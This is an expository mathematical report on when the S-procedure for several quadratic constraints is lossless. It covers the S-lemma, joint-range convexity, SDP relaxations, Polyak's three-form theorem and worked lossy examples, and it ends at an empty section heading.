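# When the S-procedure loses nothing with several quadratic constraints

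## What the S-procedure is and what it means for it to lose nothing

The S-procedure is a method for proving that one quadratic inequality follows from a list of others. It comes from control theory, where engineers often know the nonlinear part of a system only through a few quadratic inequalities. To prove that the system is stable, they have to show that some energy-like quantity decreases whenever those inequalities hold. According to *On the S-procedure and some variants* (Derinkuyu and Pınar, 2006), Lur'e and Postnikov used the method in 1944 without a theoretical justification, and Yakubovich and his students supplied one in 1971. The S stands for stability. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) traces the name to a book by Aizerman and Gantmacher, which uses an auxiliary matrix S in a stability proof.

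The S-procedure is attractive because it replaces a hard question about quadratic inequalities with a search that standard software does efficiently, over a few numbers subject to one matrix inequality. The original question is hard because systems of quadratic inequalities can express integer programming (the pair x² − x ≥ 0 and x − x² ≥ 0 forces x to be 0 or 1), so nobody expects a fast method that settles all of them. However, the search may find no such numbers even when the statement being tested is true. This report concerns the cases in which that cannot happen.

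### The implication and its certificate

A quadratic form on Rⁿ is a function x'Ax, where A is a symmetric n × n matrix. A quadratic function x'Ax + b'x + c may also have linear and constant terms. The matrix A is positive semidefinite, written A ⪰ 0, if x'Ax ≥ 0 for every x, or equivalently, if A has no negative eigenvalue. It is positive definite if x'Ax > 0 for every nonzero x.

Take quadratic functions f, g₁, …, gₘ. The claim to be proved is the implication

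> if g₁(x) ≥ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≥ 0, then f(x) ≥ 0.

The S-procedure looks for multipliers τ₁, …, τₘ, all nonnegative, such that

> f(x) − τ₁g₁(x) − … − τₘgₘ(x) ≥ 0 for every x in Rⁿ.

Such multipliers guarantee that f is nonnegative wherever every gᵢ is, because at any such point f(x) is at least τ₁g₁(x) + … + τₘgₘ(x), which has no negative terms. If all the functions are quadratic forms, with matrices F, G₁, …, Gₘ, the certificate is the single condition F − τ₁G₁ − … − τₘGₘ ⪰ 0, which is linear in the unknown τ's.

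The converse can fail even with one variable and two linear constraints. If x ≥ 0 and 1 − x ≥ 0, then x(1 − x) ≥ 0. But x − x² − τ₁x − τ₂(1 − x) tends to minus infinity as x grows, because the −x² term outgrows the linear terms, so no multipliers make it nonnegative for every x. Multiplying the two constraints together proves the inequality, but the S-procedure can only add them with constant weights. Pólik and Terlaky open their survey with a similar case, in which u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 together imply uv ≥ 1, although no weighted sum of the constraints proves it.

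The S-procedure is lossless for a class of problems if multipliers exist for every problem in the class whose implication is true. Otherwise it is lossy. Multipliers prove the implication whether or not the class is lossless, so losslessness matters only when the search for them fails. The failure shows that the implication is false if the class is lossless, but is inconclusive otherwise.

### Turning functions into forms

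Most of the known theorems concern forms, and one added coordinate turns a function into a form. Given f(x) = x'Ax + b'x + c, introduce a variable t and multiply each term by the power of t that brings its degree up to two:

> f̂(t, x) = x'Ax + t·b'x + t²c.

Setting t = 1 gives back f. The matrix of f̂ has c in its top left corner, b/2 along the rest of the first row and column, and A in the remaining block. f̂ is nonnegative everywhere exactly when f is, since f̂(t, x) = t²f(x/t) for t ≠ 0, and the values at t = 0 are limits of these. So the certificate for functions is again one matrix inequality, with one more row and column than before.

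The implication can fail after homogenisation, because homogenising adds the points with t = 0. These points represent directions to infinity, where only the quadratic parts matter. In the example above, the homogenised implication is that tx ≥ 0 and t(t − x) ≥ 0 imply tx − x² ≥ 0. At t = 0, x = 1, both constraints hold with equality but tx − x² = −1, so the implication is false for the forms even though it is true for the original functions.

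With a single constraint this cannot happen, provided some point satisfies the constraint strictly. Pólik and Terlaky move that point to the origin, so that g(0) > 0, and suppose that a direction x has x'A_f x < 0 and x'A_g x ≥ 0, where A_f and A_g are the matrices of the quadratic parts. Far out along the line λx, f is negative on both sides. On one side the linear term of g is nonnegative, so g is positive there, which contradicts the original implication. With two constraints, the linear terms may be nonnegative only on opposite sides. Centred at x = 1/2, the constraints of the example are 1/2 + z ≥ 0 and 1/2 − z ≥ 0, so the first fails when z is large and negative, and the second when z is large and positive. A theorem about several quadratic forms therefore does not automatically hold for several quadratic functions.

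### The joint range and the separating plane

There is a geometric way to see what the certificate can and cannot detect. Collect the values of all the functions into one vector, (f(x), g₁(x), …, gₘ(x)), and let x run over the whole space. The resulting set in R^(m+1) is the joint range. A counterexample to the implication is a point of the joint range inside the forbidden set

> K = {(u₀, u₁, …, uₘ) : u₀ < 0 and u₁, …, uₘ ≥ 0},

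so the implication is true exactly when the joint range misses K. The set K is convex. The joint range need not be.

Multipliers τ₁, …, τₘ define a plane through the origin, u₀ − τ₁u₁ − … − τₘuₘ = 0. The certificate requires the left side to be nonnegative on the joint range, and it is always negative on K. If the joint range lies on one side of a plane, so does its convex hull. So if the hull intersects K but the joint range does not, the implication is true but no multipliers certify it.

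Now suppose that the joint range is convex and misses K. Two disjoint convex sets have a separating plane, so there are numbers α₀, …, αₘ, not all zero, for which α₀u₀ − α₁u₁ − … − αₘuₘ is at least zero on the joint range and at most zero on K. In K the coordinate u₀ can go to minus infinity and each other coordinate to plus infinity, and this forces every αᵢ to be nonnegative. The result is

> α₀f(x) ≥ α₁g₁(x) + … + αₘgₘ(x) for every x.

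If α₀ is positive, divide by it, and τᵢ = αᵢ/α₀ are the multipliers.

The Slater condition, which requires one point x̄ with gᵢ(x̄) > 0 for every i, rules out the case α₀ = 0. In that case the inequality would be 0 ≥ α₁g₁(x) + … + αₘgₘ(x), but the right-hand side is positive at x̄. Without such a point the procedure can fail even for one constraint. Let g(x) = −x² and f(x) = x. The constraint allows only x = 0, where f is zero, so the implication holds. Yet x + τx² is negative for small negative x, whatever τ is. A separating plane exists here, but it gives only −x² ≤ 0, which does not involve f. Fradkov's theorem in *Conic S-procedure and constrained dissipativity* separates the roles of the two assumptions in the same way. Convexity alone yields a nonnegative weight on f, and the strict point allows one to set that weight to 1.

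In *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure*, De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty (2021) show that, under the Slater condition, multipliers exist if and only if the convex hull of the joint range does not intersect K. Their proof does not assume that the functions are quadratic.

They also stress that the joint range need not be convex. Raising the value of f, or lowering that of some gᵢ, never moves a point from outside K into it, so one can add all the points reachable by such moves before checking convexity. The resulting set, called the upper image, is the joint range of f, −g₁, …, −gₘ with every vector of nonnegative numbers added to it. (The minus signs are there because the definition presupposes constraints of the form "≤ 0".) If the upper image is convex and the Slater condition holds, multipliers are guaranteed to exist. The upper image can be convex even when the joint range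 is not. For the functions 2x² − y² and x + y on the plane, De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty find that the pairs (u, v) of values fill the nonconvex region u ≥ −2v², while the upper image is the whole plane.

With one constraint, the S-procedure loses nothing as long as some point satisfies the constraint strictly. This result is the S-lemma, which Yakubovich derived from Dines's 1941 proof that the joint range of two quadratic forms is convex. It states that if f and g are quadratic functions on Rⁿ and g(x̄) > 0 for some x̄, then f ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0 exactly when some τ ≥ 0 makes f − τg nonnegative everywhere. Two quadratic functions can have a nonconvex joint range, as the last example showed, but their upper image is always convex. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete proof.

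For three functions, De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty conjectured in 2021 that convexity of the upper image can fail, but said they had no counterexample. Nguyen and colleagues point to one from earlier work, in one real variable. In the sign convention used here, it is f = x − x², g₁ = 1 − x² and g₂ = x. The constraints confine x to the interval from 0 to 1, where f is nonnegative, and x = 1/2 satisfies both strictly. For f − τ₁g₁ − τ₂g₂ to be nonnegative for all x, τ₁ must be at least 1, because the coefficient of x² is τ₁ − 1. But at x = 0 the expression equals −τ₁, so τ₁ must also be 0. Therefore no multipliers exist, and since the Slater condition holds, the upper image cannot be convex.

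### The relaxation and the rank count

The other way to look at the S-procedure starts from the search for a counterexample. Write ⟨A, X⟩ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries of two symmetric matrices. Then x'Ax = ⟨A, xx'⟩, so a quadratic form in x is a linear function of the matrix xx'. For forms, a counterexample is a matrix X = xx' with

> ⟨F, X⟩ < 0 and ⟨Gᵢ, X⟩ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, m.

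The nonzero matrices xx' are exactly the positive semidefinite matrices of rank one, and the rank condition is the only nonconvex part of the problem. The semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxation drops this condition and accepts any X ⪰ 0. For quadratic functions, the relaxation uses the homogenised matrices and fixes the top left entry of X at 1.

Every X ⪰ 0 is a sum of matrices of the form xx', so its vector of values is a sum of points in the joint range. For quadratic forms, rescaling x rescales all the values by the same factor, so the set of these sums is the convex hull of the joint range. The relaxation therefore replaces the joint range with its convex hull, and whether multipliers exist depends on that hull.

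The search for multipliers is the dual of this relaxed problem. If there is a relaxed counterexample X, no multipliers exist, because ⟨F − τ₁G₁ − … − τₘGₘ, X⟩ would be negative, and the inner product ⟨·, ·⟩ of two positive semidefinite matrices is never negative. Conversely, Pólik and Terlaky use convex duality to show that, under the Slater condition, multipliers exist whenever there is no relaxed counterexample. So for forms that satisfy this condition, the S-procedure loses nothing exactly when the existence of a relaxed counterexample implies the existence of a genuine one, meaning one of rank one.

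This makes the rank of solutions worth counting. The Barvinok–Pataki bound states that if m linear constraints on a positive semidefinite matrix have any solution, they have one whose rank r satisfies

> r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m.

The proof starts from an extreme point X of the solution set, meaning a solution that is not the midpoint of two others. One exists because the set contains no complete line. Let r be the rank of X, and write X = VV', where V is an n × r matrix of full column rank. For any symmetric r × r matrix H and any small enough s > 0, the matrices V(I + sH)V' and V(I − sH)V' are positive semidefinite, and X is their midpoint. H has r(r + 1)/2 free entries, and keeping the m constraint values unchanged imposes m linear equations on them. If there were more entries than equations, some nonzero H would satisfy them all. The two matrices would then be different solutions with midpoint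 X, which is impossible because X is extreme. So r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m.

One or two equations thus guarantee a solution of rank one, three to five a solution of rank at most two, and six to nine a solution of rank at most three. In the S-procedure, f contributes an equation as well as each gᵢ. With a single gᵢ, fixing ⟨F, X⟩ and ⟨G, X⟩ at their values for the relaxed counterexample gives two equations, so a rank-one matrix attains the same values. This proves the S-lemma for forms. A second constraint adds a third equation, which weakens the guarantee to rank two, and the S-procedure can then lose something. However, Barvinok showed that rank one is still attainable with three equations if n ≥ 3 and the solution set is bounded. This is one route to Polyak's theorem on three forms, the subject of the next section.

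### A lossy example in two variables

Two constraints on two real variables are enough to see all of this fail at once. Let

> g₁ = y(2x − y), g₂ = (y − x)(3x − y), f = (y − x)(2x − y).

If x = 0, then g₁ = −y², so g₁ ≥ 0 leaves only the origin. If x ≠ 0, we can divide by x² and write s = y/x. The first constraint becomes s(2 − s) ≥ 0, so 0 ≤ s ≤ 2. The second becomes (s − 1)(3 − s) ≥ 0, so 1 ≤ s ≤ 3. Together they give 1 ≤ s ≤ 2, where (s − 1)(2 − s) is nonnegative, so the implication holds. The Slater condition also holds, since both constraint functions equal 3/4 at (1, 3/2).

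No nonnegative multipliers τ₁ and τ₂ make f − τ₁g₁ − τ₂g₂ nonnegative everywhere. At (1, 1), f, g₁ and g₂ equal 0, 1 and 0, so the expression equals −τ₁, and τ₁ must be zero. At (1, 2), they equal 0, 0 and 1, so τ₂ must also be zero. The expression is then just f, which is not nonnegative everywhere because f(0, 1) = −1.

The same three points show that the joint range is not convex. At (0, 1) all three functions equal −1. The value vectors (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) sum to (−1, 0, 0), which lies in the forbidden set K, so the convex hull of the joint range meets K although the joint range does not. Adding the matrices xx' of the three points gives the relaxed counterexample itself, which has diagonal entries 2 and 6 and off-diagonal entry 3. Its determinant is 3, so its rank is two, the highest that the rank count allows for three equations. No matrix of lower rank gives the same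 values, because a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has three free entries and the three forms are linearly independent, so the three values determine the matrix.

The values x², xy and y² satisfy x²·y² = (xy)², which is the equation of the surface of a cone. The joint range of these forms is a tilted copy of that surface. The relaxation adds the interior of the cone, and K intersects that interior.

Hoang and Nguyen (2026) show in *Hidden Convexity of the Joint Range of Three Quadratic Forms and Applications* that the upper image of three forms is convex if and only if some nonnegative combination of the three matrices, with weights not all zero, is positive semidefinite or some vector makes all three forms negative. Both conditions fail for f, −g₁ and −g₂. The points (1, 1) and (1, 2) rule out the first just as they ruled out the multipliers, and a vector that satisfied the second would be a counterexample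 to the implication, which is true. So the upper image, like the joint range, is not convex in this example. Pólik and Terlaky give another two-variable example, also built from products of linear factors, with the constants 1.1, 0.818 and 1.344. There the identity matrix is the relaxed counterexample.

That the procedure is lossy for these two constraints does not make it useless for them. Keep g₁ and g₂ and ask instead whether xy ≥ 0. With τ₁ = 1/2 and τ₂ = 0,

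> xy − ½·y(2x − y) = y²/2,

which is never negative, and the proof is done. In terms of optimisation, the minimum of xy over the constraint set is 0 and so is the minimum of its relaxation. For f = (y − x)(2x − y) the true minimum is also 0, but scaling up the relaxed counterexample drives the relaxed value to minus infinity. An SDP relaxation is exact when the two optimal values agree, and that is a property of one objective with one set of constraints. Losslessness asks for more, namely that no true implication in the class escapes. A theorem of the second kind can settle a question before anyone computes anything. Exactness one can often check only afterwards: if the solver returns an optimal X of rank one, X = xx' supplies an actual minimiser x, and the relaxation was exact for that objective, with nothing implied about the next one.

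## Three quadratic forms in three or more real variables

Two constraints and an objective make three forms, and the two-variable example above shows that the joint range of three forms need not be convex. Polyak proved in 1998 that it is convex if there are at least three variables and some weighted sum of the three matrices, with weights of any sign, is positive definite (a definite combination). The resulting S-procedure theorem allows two constraints and an objective, each with its own constant but no linear terms.

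### Why two forms are easier than three

Dines proved in 1941 that two quadratic forms have a convex joint range in any dimension. The proof in Pólik and Terlaky starts from two vectors x and y with value vectors u and v. If u and v lie on one line through the origin, rescaling x and y produces the whole segment between them. Otherwise, the proof varies θ in x cos θ + y sin θ. The value vector is u at θ = 0 and v at both θ = π/2 and θ = −π/2, because y and −y have the same values. On at least one of these two quarter turns, the ray from the origin through the value vector sweeps across the entire segment from u to v. Every point of the segment therefore lies on the same ray as some attained value, and rescaling the vector x cos θ + y sin θ that gives this value attains the point.

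With three forms, the value vectors lie in three-dimensional space, where a ray moving from u to v can go around the segment between them, so varying a single angle no longer guarantees that the ray passes through every point of the segment.

Brickman took an intermediate step in 1961. He kept two forms but restricted x to the unit sphere, where x cannot be rescaled, and showed that the pairs of values still fill a convex set if n ≥ 3. This is false for n = 2, because on the unit circle the pairs (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂) trace out a circle without its interior.

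### The proof of Polyak's convexity theorem

Polyak derived his theorem from Brickman's. One can also prove it directly by reducing the rank of a matrix, which makes it easy to see where each hypothesis is used.

Suppose that three forms have a definite combination. A change of coordinates turns this combination into |x|². At least one form has a nonzero weight in it, so we can replace that form by |x|². This replacement applies an invertible linear map to the value vectors, so it does not affect convexity.

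For any nonzero X ⪰ 0, we need a vector z such that zz' gives the same three values as X. We can scale X to have trace 1, so |x|² has the value 1 at X. If the other two forms have values a and b at X, we subtract a|x|² from the first and b|x|² from the second. The resulting forms p and q are both zero at X, so it is enough to find a unit vector z with p(z) = q(z) = 0.

Write X as a sum of rank-one matrices xᵢxᵢ'. The values p(xᵢ) sum to zero. If p is positive at one of these vectors, x, and negative at another, y, replace the pair by

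> (x + αy)/√(1 + α²) and (y − αx)/√(1 + α²).

The sum xx' + yy' stays the same for every α, and some α makes p zero at the new first vector. Repeating this step gives a decomposition in which p(xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

The values q(xᵢ) also sum to zero. If some q(xᵢ) is zero, then xᵢ, rescaled to unit length, is the z we want. Otherwise there are x and y with p(x) = p(y) = 0 and q(x) > 0 > q(y), so x and y are linearly independent.

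Since n ≥ 3, we can add a third direction and consider the zeros of p in a three-dimensional space that contains x and y. They form a plane, two planes that meet in a line, a double cone, or the whole space. Removing the origin leaves each of these sets connected, except the double cone, which splits into two mirror-image halves. The forms take the same values at −y and y, so we can choose the sign of y to put it in the same half as x. A path of zeros of p then connects x to y without passing through the origin. Since q changes sign along this path, it is zero at some point on it, and rescaling that point gives z. Pólik and Terlaky credit this connectedness argument to Pépin.

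In two variables, the zeros of p can be a pair of lines through the origin, with x on one line and y on the other. Every path from x to y along these lines passes through the origin. This happens for p = x₁² − x₂² and q = 2x₁x₂, which have no common zero apart from the origin.

The definite combination matters when we rescale z. If the third form were not |x|², it might be zero at z, and then no rescaling could give it the required value. Polyak's own example, which Hoang and Nguyen reuse, shows this:

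> f₁ = (x₁ + x₂)x₃, f₂ = 2x₁² − x₂², f₃ = x₃².

When x₃ = 0, every linear combination of the three forms reduces to a multiple of 2x₁² − x₂², so no combination is definite. At the points (−1, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 1), the vector (f₁, f₂, f₃) equals (1, −2, 1) and (−1, −2, 1). No point attains the midpoint (0, −2, 1) of these two vectors, because f₃ = 1 requires x₃ = ±1, f₁ = 0 then requires x₂ = −x₁, and f₂ is then x₁², which cannot equal −2. Here f₁ and f₂ + 2f₃ play the roles of p and q. Their common zeros are the multiples of (1, √2, 0) and (1, −√2, 0), but f₃ vanishes at all of them. Setting x₃ = 1 in f₁ and f₂ gives the pair x + y and 2x² − y² from the previous section, with its nonconvex region.

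Derinkuyu and Pınar state Polyak's theorem as an equivalence, saying that a definite combination exists if and only if the joint range is a closed convex cone containing no line. The cone condition alone does not guarantee a definite combination. For example, three copies of x₁² have a single ray as their joint range but no definite combination. The equivalence holds if the forms have no common zero besides the origin, because every nonzero point then gives a nonzero value vector, and some plane through the origin has all of these vectors strictly on one side.

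The same separation argument gives a theorem that Finsler proved in the 1930s and Calabi proved independently in 1964. For n ≥ 3, two forms have a definite combination if and only if they have no common zero besides the origin. If they have no other common zero, Brickman's convex set of values on the sphere does not contain the origin, so a line strictly separates the set from the origin. The coefficients of the line's normal vector are the weights of the definite combination.

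### Two constraints with constants

Polyak's theorem on the S-procedure, in the sign convention used here, is as follows.

> Let n ≥ 3, and let f(x) = x'Fx + φ, g₁(x) = x'G₁x + γ₁ and g₂(x) = x'G₂x + γ₂. Suppose that μ₁G₁ + μ₂G₂ is positive definite for some real μ₁ and μ₂, and that some x̄ has g₁(x̄) > 0 and g₂(x̄) > 0. Then g₁(x) ≥ 0 and g₂(x) ≥ 0 imply f(x) ≥ 0 if and only if there are τ₁, τ₂ ≥ 0 with F − τ₁G₁ − τ₂G₂ ⪰ 0 and φ − τ₁γ₁ − τ₂γ₂ ≥ 0.

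A definite combination of G₁ and G₂ is also a definite combination of F, G₁ and G₂, with weight zero on F, so by the convexity theorem the three forms have a convex joint range. Adding the constants only shifts this set, so it stays convex, and the separating plane from the previous section gives the multipliers. Because there are no linear terms, the homogenised matrix is block diagonal, and the certificate splits into a matrix inequality and a scalar one.

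The definiteness hypothesis concerns only the constraints, so once it holds, the S-procedure is lossless for every objective without linear terms. By Calabi's theorem, the hypothesis holds exactly when x'G₁x and x'G₂x have no common zero besides the origin.

For a numerical instance, take the claim that

> if x² + y² + z² ≤ 9 and x² − z² ≥ 3, then y(x + z) ≤ 6.

The second constraint splits the feasible set into two pieces, one with x > 0 and one with x < 0, so this is not a convex problem. The matrix of x² + y² + z² is the identity, which gives the definite combination, and the point (5/2, 0, 0) satisfies both constraints strictly. Multipliers must satisfy 9τ₁ − 3τ₂ ≤ 6 and make the matrix

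| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | τ₁ − τ₂ | −1/2 | 0 |
| y | −1/2 | τ₁ | −1/2 |
| z | 0 | −1/2 | τ₁ + τ₂ |

positive semidefinite. The choice τ₁ = 3/4 and τ₂ = 1/4 works, since

> 6 − y(x + z) − ¾(9 − x² − y² − z²) − ¼(x² − z² − 3) = ½(x − y)² + (z − y/2)².

At the point (2, 2, 1), the right-hand side is zero, both constraints hold with equality, and y(x + z) = 6, so the bound is the best possible. With the ball constraint alone, the maximum would be 9/√2, about 6.36.

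Foucart and Liao (2021), in *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces*, use the theorem to choose a regularisation parameter when learning a function from measurements with bounded error. One quantity they need is the largest norm of an element h that lies within ε of a given subspace V and whose measurement vector Λh has norm at most η. If P is the projector onto the orthogonal complement of V, the constraints are ε² − |Ph|² ≥ 0 and η² − |Λh|² ≥ 0, with no linear terms. Some combination of their quadratic forms is definite as long as no nonzero element of V has Λh = 0, which Foucart and Liao assume throughout. By Polyak's theorem, the square of the largest norm is then the optimal value of a small semidefinite program, which minimises ε²c + η²d over c, d ≥ 0 with cP + dΛ'Λ ⪰ I.

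The condition n ≥ 3 matters less in this theorem than in the one about convexity. Suppose n = 2 and G₁ and G₂ have a definite combination. Then both are diagonal in suitable coordinates, so the constraints involve only x₁² and x₂². Given a relaxed counterexample X, we can replace its off-diagonal entry by √(X₁₁X₂₂) or −√(X₁₁X₂₂), whichever makes ⟨F, X⟩ smaller. The constraint values do not change, the value of f does not rise, and the new matrix has rank one. So the S-procedure loses nothing in two variables either. Pólik and Terlaky list this case for forms without constants.

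The dimension matters when the definite combination has to include F. Pólik and Terlaky's version of the theorem allows such combinations for n ≥ 3, but the two-variable lossy example shows that the result does not extend to n = 2. In that example −8f + 2g₁ + 5g₂ = x² + y², yet no multipliers exist. Adding z² to both constraint functions changes the combination to x² + y² + 7z². There are still no multipliers, since any that worked would also work at z = 0, which is the two-variable case. By the theorem, the implication, which held in two variables, must now be false, and at (0, 1, 1) both constraints do hold while f = −1.

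### Replacing the joint range by the upper image

The S-procedure needs only a convex upper image. For the forms f, −g₁ and −g₂ without their constants, the October 2026 theorem of Hoang and Nguyen from the previous section makes this equivalent to one of two conditions:

- the semidefinite condition: λ₀F − λ₁G₁ − λ₂G₂ ⪰ 0 for some nonnegative λ₀, λ₁, λ₂, not all zero;
- the common direction: some d has d'Fd < 0, d'G₁d > 0 and d'G₂d > 0.

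The number of variables n is unrestricted and no matrix has to be definite, because the rank reduction needs only inequalities, whereas Polyak's theorem requires equalities. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ be the three matrices. Hoang and Nguyen show that, under the semidefinite condition, for every X ⪰ 0 there is a vector x with x'Aᵢx ≤ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ for all three i.

The proof minimises the trace over all Z ⪰ 0 with ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩ ≤ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ and picks an extreme point Z of the set of minimisers. By the rank count, Z has rank at most two. If the rank is two, then Z = VV' for some V of size n × 2. All three inequalities must then hold with equality, and the 2 × 2 matrices Bᵢ = V'AᵢV must be linearly independent. So for each i there is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix Hᵢ that has inner product 1 with Bᵢ and 0 with the other two. Replacing the identity matrix I with I − sHᵢ lowers the i-th value by s and leaves the other two unchanged.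 The semidefinite condition guarantees that some Hᵢ has a positive eigenvalue. For that i, increasing s eventually makes I − sHᵢ singular while it is still positive semidefinite, and V(I − sHᵢ)V' then has rank at most one. The argument doesn't need a third dimension because the constraints are inequalities, which allow one value to drop.

In Polyak's nonconvex example, f₃ = x₃² is itself positive semidefinite, so the upper image is convex. The midpoint (0, −2, 1), which is missing from the image, belongs to the upper image because the forms take the values (0, −2, 0) at (0, √2, 0), and adding 1 to the third value gives another point of the upper image.

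A negative example from the same paper consists of x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₃x₁. Their product is (x₁x₂x₃)², so they cannot all be negative at once. Every combination has zeros on its diagonal, so the only positive semidefinite one is zero. Both conditions fail, and the upper image is not convex, because at each of the points (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) a different form equals −1 and the other two equal 0. The average of these three value vectors has only negative entries, so it lies outside the upper image.

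This example leads to a lossy problem in three variables without linear terms:

> if x₂x₃ ≤ −1 and x₃x₁ ≤ −1, then x₁x₂ ≥ 0.

The implication is true, because x₁ and x₂ must both have the opposite sign to x₃. The point (−2, −2, 1) satisfies the constraints strictly. But a certificate would need a positive semidefinite quadratic form with an x₁x₂ term and no squared terms, and none exists. So one cannot simply drop the assumption in Polyak's theorem that some linear combination of the forms is definite.

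Hoang and Nguyen derive an S-lemma from their characterisation. If the semidefinite condition and the Slater condition hold, then f ≥ 0 follows from g₁ ≥ 0 and g₂ ≥ 0 exactly when multipliers exist, for any constants φ, γ₁ and γ₂. This S-lemma covers cases that Polyak's theorem does not. For instance, the slabs |a'x| ≤ 1 and |b'x| ≤ 1 in Rⁿ with n ≥ 3 have the matrices aa' and bb'. Every linear combination of these matrices has rank at most two, so none is definite. But aa' is positive semidefinite, so the S-lemma applies.

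When all the constants are zero, however, the theorem's hypothesis already contains its conclusion. Suppose λ₀F − λ₁G₁ − λ₂G₂ ⪰ 0 and some x̄ has x̄'G₁x̄ > 0 and x̄'G₂x̄ > 0. If λ₀ were zero, this form would be negative at x̄, which is impossible. So λ₀ is positive, and λ₁/λ₀ and λ₂/λ₀ are the required multipliers.

When the constants are nonzero, the hypothesis is much weaker than the conclusion. In the numerical instance above, the semidefinite condition holds because x² + y² + z² is a convex form, which doesn't involve the number 6. By the theorem, there are multipliers that satisfy both this condition and the scalar inequality.

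For fixed matrices F, G₁ and G₂, the characterisation determines whether the S-procedure is lossless for all constants that satisfy the Slater condition. It is lossless if the semidefinite condition holds. It is also lossless if there is a common direction d, because large multiples of d violate the implication whatever the constants are, so there is nothing to certify. If neither holds, the procedure is lossy for some choice of constants. To find one, take a point (u₀, u₁, u₂) outside the upper image, which exists because the upper image is not convex. Then x'G₁x + u₁ ≥ 0 and x'G₂x + u₂ ≥ 0 imply x'Fx − u₀ ≥ 0, but no multipliers can certify this, because they would satisfy the semidefinite condition, which fails. The Slater condition holds because no nonnegative combination of −G₁ and −G₂, other than zero, is positive semidefinite. By a lemma of Yuan from 1990, some vector therefore makes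 x'G₁x and x'G₂x both positive, and a large multiple of it satisfies both constraints strictly.

### More constraints built from three matrices

Song and Xia (2021), in *Polyak’s convexity theorem, Yuan’s lemma and S-lemma*, extend Polyak's theorem to any number of forms whose matrices are all linear combinations of the same three matrices, provided those three have a definite linear combination. This works because the values of all the forms are a linear function of the values of the three basic forms, and a linear map sends a convex set to a convex set. So if n ≥ 3 and the Slater condition holds, the S-procedure is lossless for any number of constraints of this kind, again with arbitrary constants and no linear terms.

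The most useful case is two-sided bounds. The four inequalities in α₁ ≤ x'Ax ≤ β₁ and α₂ ≤ x'Bx ≤ β₂ involve only three matrices, including the objective's. In the numerical example, one could add the constraints x² + y² + z² ≥ 1 and x² − z² ≤ 8, and the S-procedure would still lose nothing for any objective that is a quadratic form plus a constant.

If every matrix in the list is a linear combination of two matrices, the identity can serve as the third, so the definiteness hypothesis holds automatically. Pólik and Terlaky had already stated this case but, as Song and Xia point out, omitted the Slater condition it requires. Dines's theorem also follows, even for n = 1 and n = 2, if we add two variables that the two forms do not depend on.

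The extension does not reach four linearly independent forms. Polyak already had an example of such forms with a definite combination and a nonconvex joint range. A lossy example in Pólik and Terlaky has three constraints in R³:

> g₁ = 2.1x₁² − x₂² − x₃², g₂ = 2.1x₂² − x₁² − x₃², g₃ = 2.1x₃² − x₁² − x₂²,

with f = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + 2.2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁). The constraint functions add up to 0.1|x|², so they have a definite combination, and all three are positive at (1, 1, 1).

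Pólik and Terlaky confirm the implication with a plot, but a short calculation also works. The constraints require each xᵢ² to be at least |x|²/3.1. If we scale x so that |x|² = 3.1, every xᵢ² lies between 1 and 1.1, so |x₁ + x₂ + x₃| is at least 2 − √1.1, about 0.95, whatever the signs. At this scale f = 1.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − 0.31, so f is positive. But the matrix X with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere gives each constraint the value 0.2 and f the value −0.6, so it is a relaxed counterexample and no multipliers exist.

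Three independent constraints thus need either more structure or a test for the individual problem. In *On the tightness of an SDP relaxation* (Mathematical Programming, 2025), Ai, Liang and Yuan study individual problems with three constraints in real variables or four in complex ones, all without linear terms. They call the relaxation tight when it is exact.

### What linear terms change

Adding linear terms to the forms changes the shape of their joint range, whereas adding constants only shifts it. If we homogenise three quadratic functions with an extra variable t, their values are those of three forms at points where t² = 1. The joint range of the functions is therefore the slice of the joint range of four forms where the fourth form, t², equals 1, but Polyak's theorem covers only three forms.

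Homogenising two quadratic functions of n variables gives three forms in n + 1 variables, the third being t², so the result for three forms can be used when n ≥ 2. If the quadratic parts of the two functions have a definite combination, adding a large multiple of t² to the same combination of the homogenised functions gives a definite form, so the joint range of the two functions is convex. Even without a definite combination, their upper image is convex. Nguyen (2025), in *The Joint Range of Quadratic Mapping on Hilbert Space*, proves this by elementary geometry, in finite or infinite dimension. Take two attained value pairs and a point w on the segment between them. The functions map the straight line through the two underlying vectors to a line, a ray or a parabola in the plane. A line or a ray through both pairs contains w. If the image is a parabola and w lies inside it, draw two rays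 from w, each decreasing one coordinate and keeping the other fixed. A parabola cannot enclose two rays with different directions, so one of them meets it at an attained pair that is no larger than w in either coordinate, which puts w in the upper image.

In three-dimensional value space, the parabola can miss all the points whose coordinates are no larger than those of w. Hoang and Nguyen give an example with a single real variable, for which the whole joint range is one parabola. In S-procedure form, the constraints are

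> g₁ = 1 + t − t² ≥ 0 and g₂ = 1 + 3t − t² ≥ 0,

and the function to bound from below is h = 3t − 2t². Each constraint confines t to an interval, and together they allow t from about −0.30 to about 1.62. On that interval the minimum of h is about −1.09.

The S-procedure cannot prove any bound better than −2. If h − c − τ₁g₁ − τ₂g₂ is nonnegative for every t, then the sum of its values at t = 1 and t = −1 is also nonnegative. Both g₁ and g₂ take opposite values at these points, so their terms cancel in the sum. The values of h are 1 and −5, which leaves −4 − 2c ≥ 0, so c ≤ −2. The S-procedure does prove the bound c = −2, because h + 2 = (3/2)g₁ + (1/2)g₂. For every c strictly between −2 and −1.09, the implication is true but no multipliers exist.

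For forms with constants, one convex constraint x'Ax ≤ γ with A ⪰ 0 was enough to make the S-procedure lossless. Here both constraints are convex, but the S-procedure is still not lossless. Foucart and Liao face the same obstacle when they seek the best estimate for one particular data vector y. The constraint |Λh − y| ≤ η then contains a linear term in h, so Polyak's theorem no longer applies. Their semidefinite program for that problem assumes a complex Hilbert space, where a theorem of Beck and Eldar allows two constraints with linear terms.

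## Complex variables and repeated copies of a variable

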